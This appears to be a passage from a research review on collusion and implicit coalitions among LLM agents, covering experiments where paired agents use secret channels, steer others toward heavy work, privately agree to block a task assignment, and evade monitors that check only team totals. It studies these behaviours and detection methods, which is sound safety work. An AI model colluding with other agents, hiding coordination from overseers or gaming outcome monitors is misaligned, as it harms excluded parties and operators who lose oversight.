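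A pair may also gain without meaning to exclude anyone. Two agents with an additional channel can avoid choosing the same task, while the rest of the team has only the public channel. In one example, an agent in an uninstructed pair tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that the partner take another, so that they do not duplicate work. An instructed agent, by contrast, proposes steering the others towards the heavy work so that the pair can avoid it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

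Even pairs instructed to collude did not always succeed. Some used their messages to plan collusion but then chose ordinary actions. In a simulated hospital network, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources were much more effective than pairs of ordinary departments, which had few ways to affect the others.

### Two agents that guessed each other's reason

In these experiments, the researchers gave the pair a channel, a tool or an instruction. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports a few cases in which two agents found a reason to cooperate by themselves. Personal agents had to assign work for four employees of a simulated company. Alice and Carol, both data scientists, had to take different tasks, one of which meant working with Bob. Each had told friends in private that she would not work with him because of repeated harassment, but neither knew the other's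 reason. Their agents were instructed not to reveal anything private, so they competed for the task without Bob.

Taraz and colleagues searched 88 runs of one model, GLM-5.3-flash, for cooperation between the two agents. In four runs, the agents stopped competing and left the decision to the manager. In two of those, they told each other that they had a personal reason and agreed to go to the manager together. The researchers present these as individual examples and draw no conclusions about how often this happens.

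In one of the two runs, Alice's agent considered pressing Carol in the public channel, but reasoned that this might embarrass her and that she might also be avoiding Bob. Instead, it sent her a private message offering to approach the manager together if the task was a problem for her too. Carol's agent replied that it was. The agents agreed to put no reasons in writing and to keep both claims on the other task so that neither woman would end up with Bob by default.

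The agents agreed explicitly, so this was not an implicit coalition, but it began with an inference about the other agent's motive. Such inferences were common. In 62 of 82 separate runs, which used eight models and a stricter confidentiality rule, an agent for one of the women considered that the other woman might also be avoiding Bob. Acting on this idea is harder, because an agent that asks about the other's reason risks revealing its own.

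Agents in this experiment also misread each other, much as the programming agents did. In one run, Carol's agent called Alice's refusal "sabotage-by-stalemate" in its reasoning, although Alice had the same reason for refusing as Carol did.

The agents did not always cooperate when they knew they shared a motive. In other runs, Alice and Carol had already discussed that motive. Alice's agent read their conversation and then wrote to Carol in 105 runs. Its messages included a cooperative gesture in 74 of them. In 26, they urged the other agent to take the task with Bob and made no such gesture. The researchers examined the reasoning behind five of these demands and found that three of the agents had noted the shared motive just before making the demand. Some treated protecting their own employee as their only duty.

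In both runs where the agents refused jointly, Bob's task ended up without a data scientist. But agents that never cooperated often reached the same deadlock by refusing to give way. In the main experiment, only 16 of 70 runs with open-weight models filled both tasks. An observer who saw only the final assignments could not tell which pairs had cooperated.

### Telling protective restraint from collusion

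An agent may send similar messages and take similar actions whether it works with a partner to protect itself or to collude. Secrecy is an unreliable way to tell the two apart. Anthropic's sellers kept prices high using a public board, while Alice's and Carol's agents kept their agreement private to protect two people.

Collusion can also be defined by who is harmed. Zeng and Rudzicz adopt a definition under which a group colludes if it makes its members better off and others worse off. An implicit coalition that only limits its own use of the resource usually isn't colluding by this definition, since C also gains from the pair's restraint.

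Exclusion is harder to classify because the result depends on the baseline. In the public goods game, C earns less if A and B exclude it than if they let it free-ride, but no less than if nobody cooperated. The test must also count effects on people outside the game. In Fader and Hauser's game, two sellers that keep their prices high help the third seller but make customers pay more.

Defining collusion by harm alone is also too broad. Suppose A and B notice that C is running jobs with stolen credentials and report it to the cluster's operator. They have cooperated and C is worse off, but few people would call this collusion. A third view is that collusion depends on who disapproves of the cooperation. Hammond and colleagues take this view when they define collusion as undesirable cooperation. An operator might approve if A and B excluded C for overloading the cluster, but object if they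 excluded it to win its customers, even if their actions were identical.

This view fits ordinary usage better, but an observer has nothing to measure until someone decides whose disapproval counts. Alice and Carol would probably approve of what their agents did, but Bob might disapprove, and so might the product manager, who needed both tasks filled.

A more practical test, for an observer who can run experiments, is to replace C with an agent that cooperates. If A and B are protecting themselves, they should let the new agent share the benefits. Fader and Hauser's COALITION program, for example, returns to full cooperation when both rivals cooperate. A pair that follows the *Liar's Bar* hints keeps targeting the others whatever they do. In both Zeng and Rudzicz's games and Nakamura and colleagues' teams, the outsiders had done nothing to provoke the pair, so any attempt by the pair to gain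 at the outsiders' expense was not defensive.

The coalition advantage can also help identify an implicit coalition. When A and B contribute at ρ = 2 and C always defects, A and B could each earn 0.33 more by withholding, while C could not earn more by contributing. The coalition advantage is therefore −0.33. If A and B instead withhold while C contributes, it is +0.33. A negative value means that the pair is giving up more than the outsider, which is typical of an implicit coalition. But it does not show that the pair is harmless to people outside the game, since two sellers holding prices up in Fader and Hauser's game would also have a negative value.

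Monitoring only the team's total result can miss collusion entirely. In the hospital network, Nakamura and colleagues told some pairs to benefit themselves without reducing the total. When a pair included the resource manager, the team's overall regret stayed about as low as it was without collusion, and the pair usually did better than the outsiders. Auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

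The excluded agent may not notice what is happening. Taraz and colleagues examined the reasoning of Bob's agent in 70 runs. In 32 of them, Alice's or Carol's agent had revealed that Bob was the problem, and Bob's agent explicitly considered this possibility in 29. In the other 38 runs, it explicitly considered the possibility in only 8, and eventually dismissed it in 6 of those.
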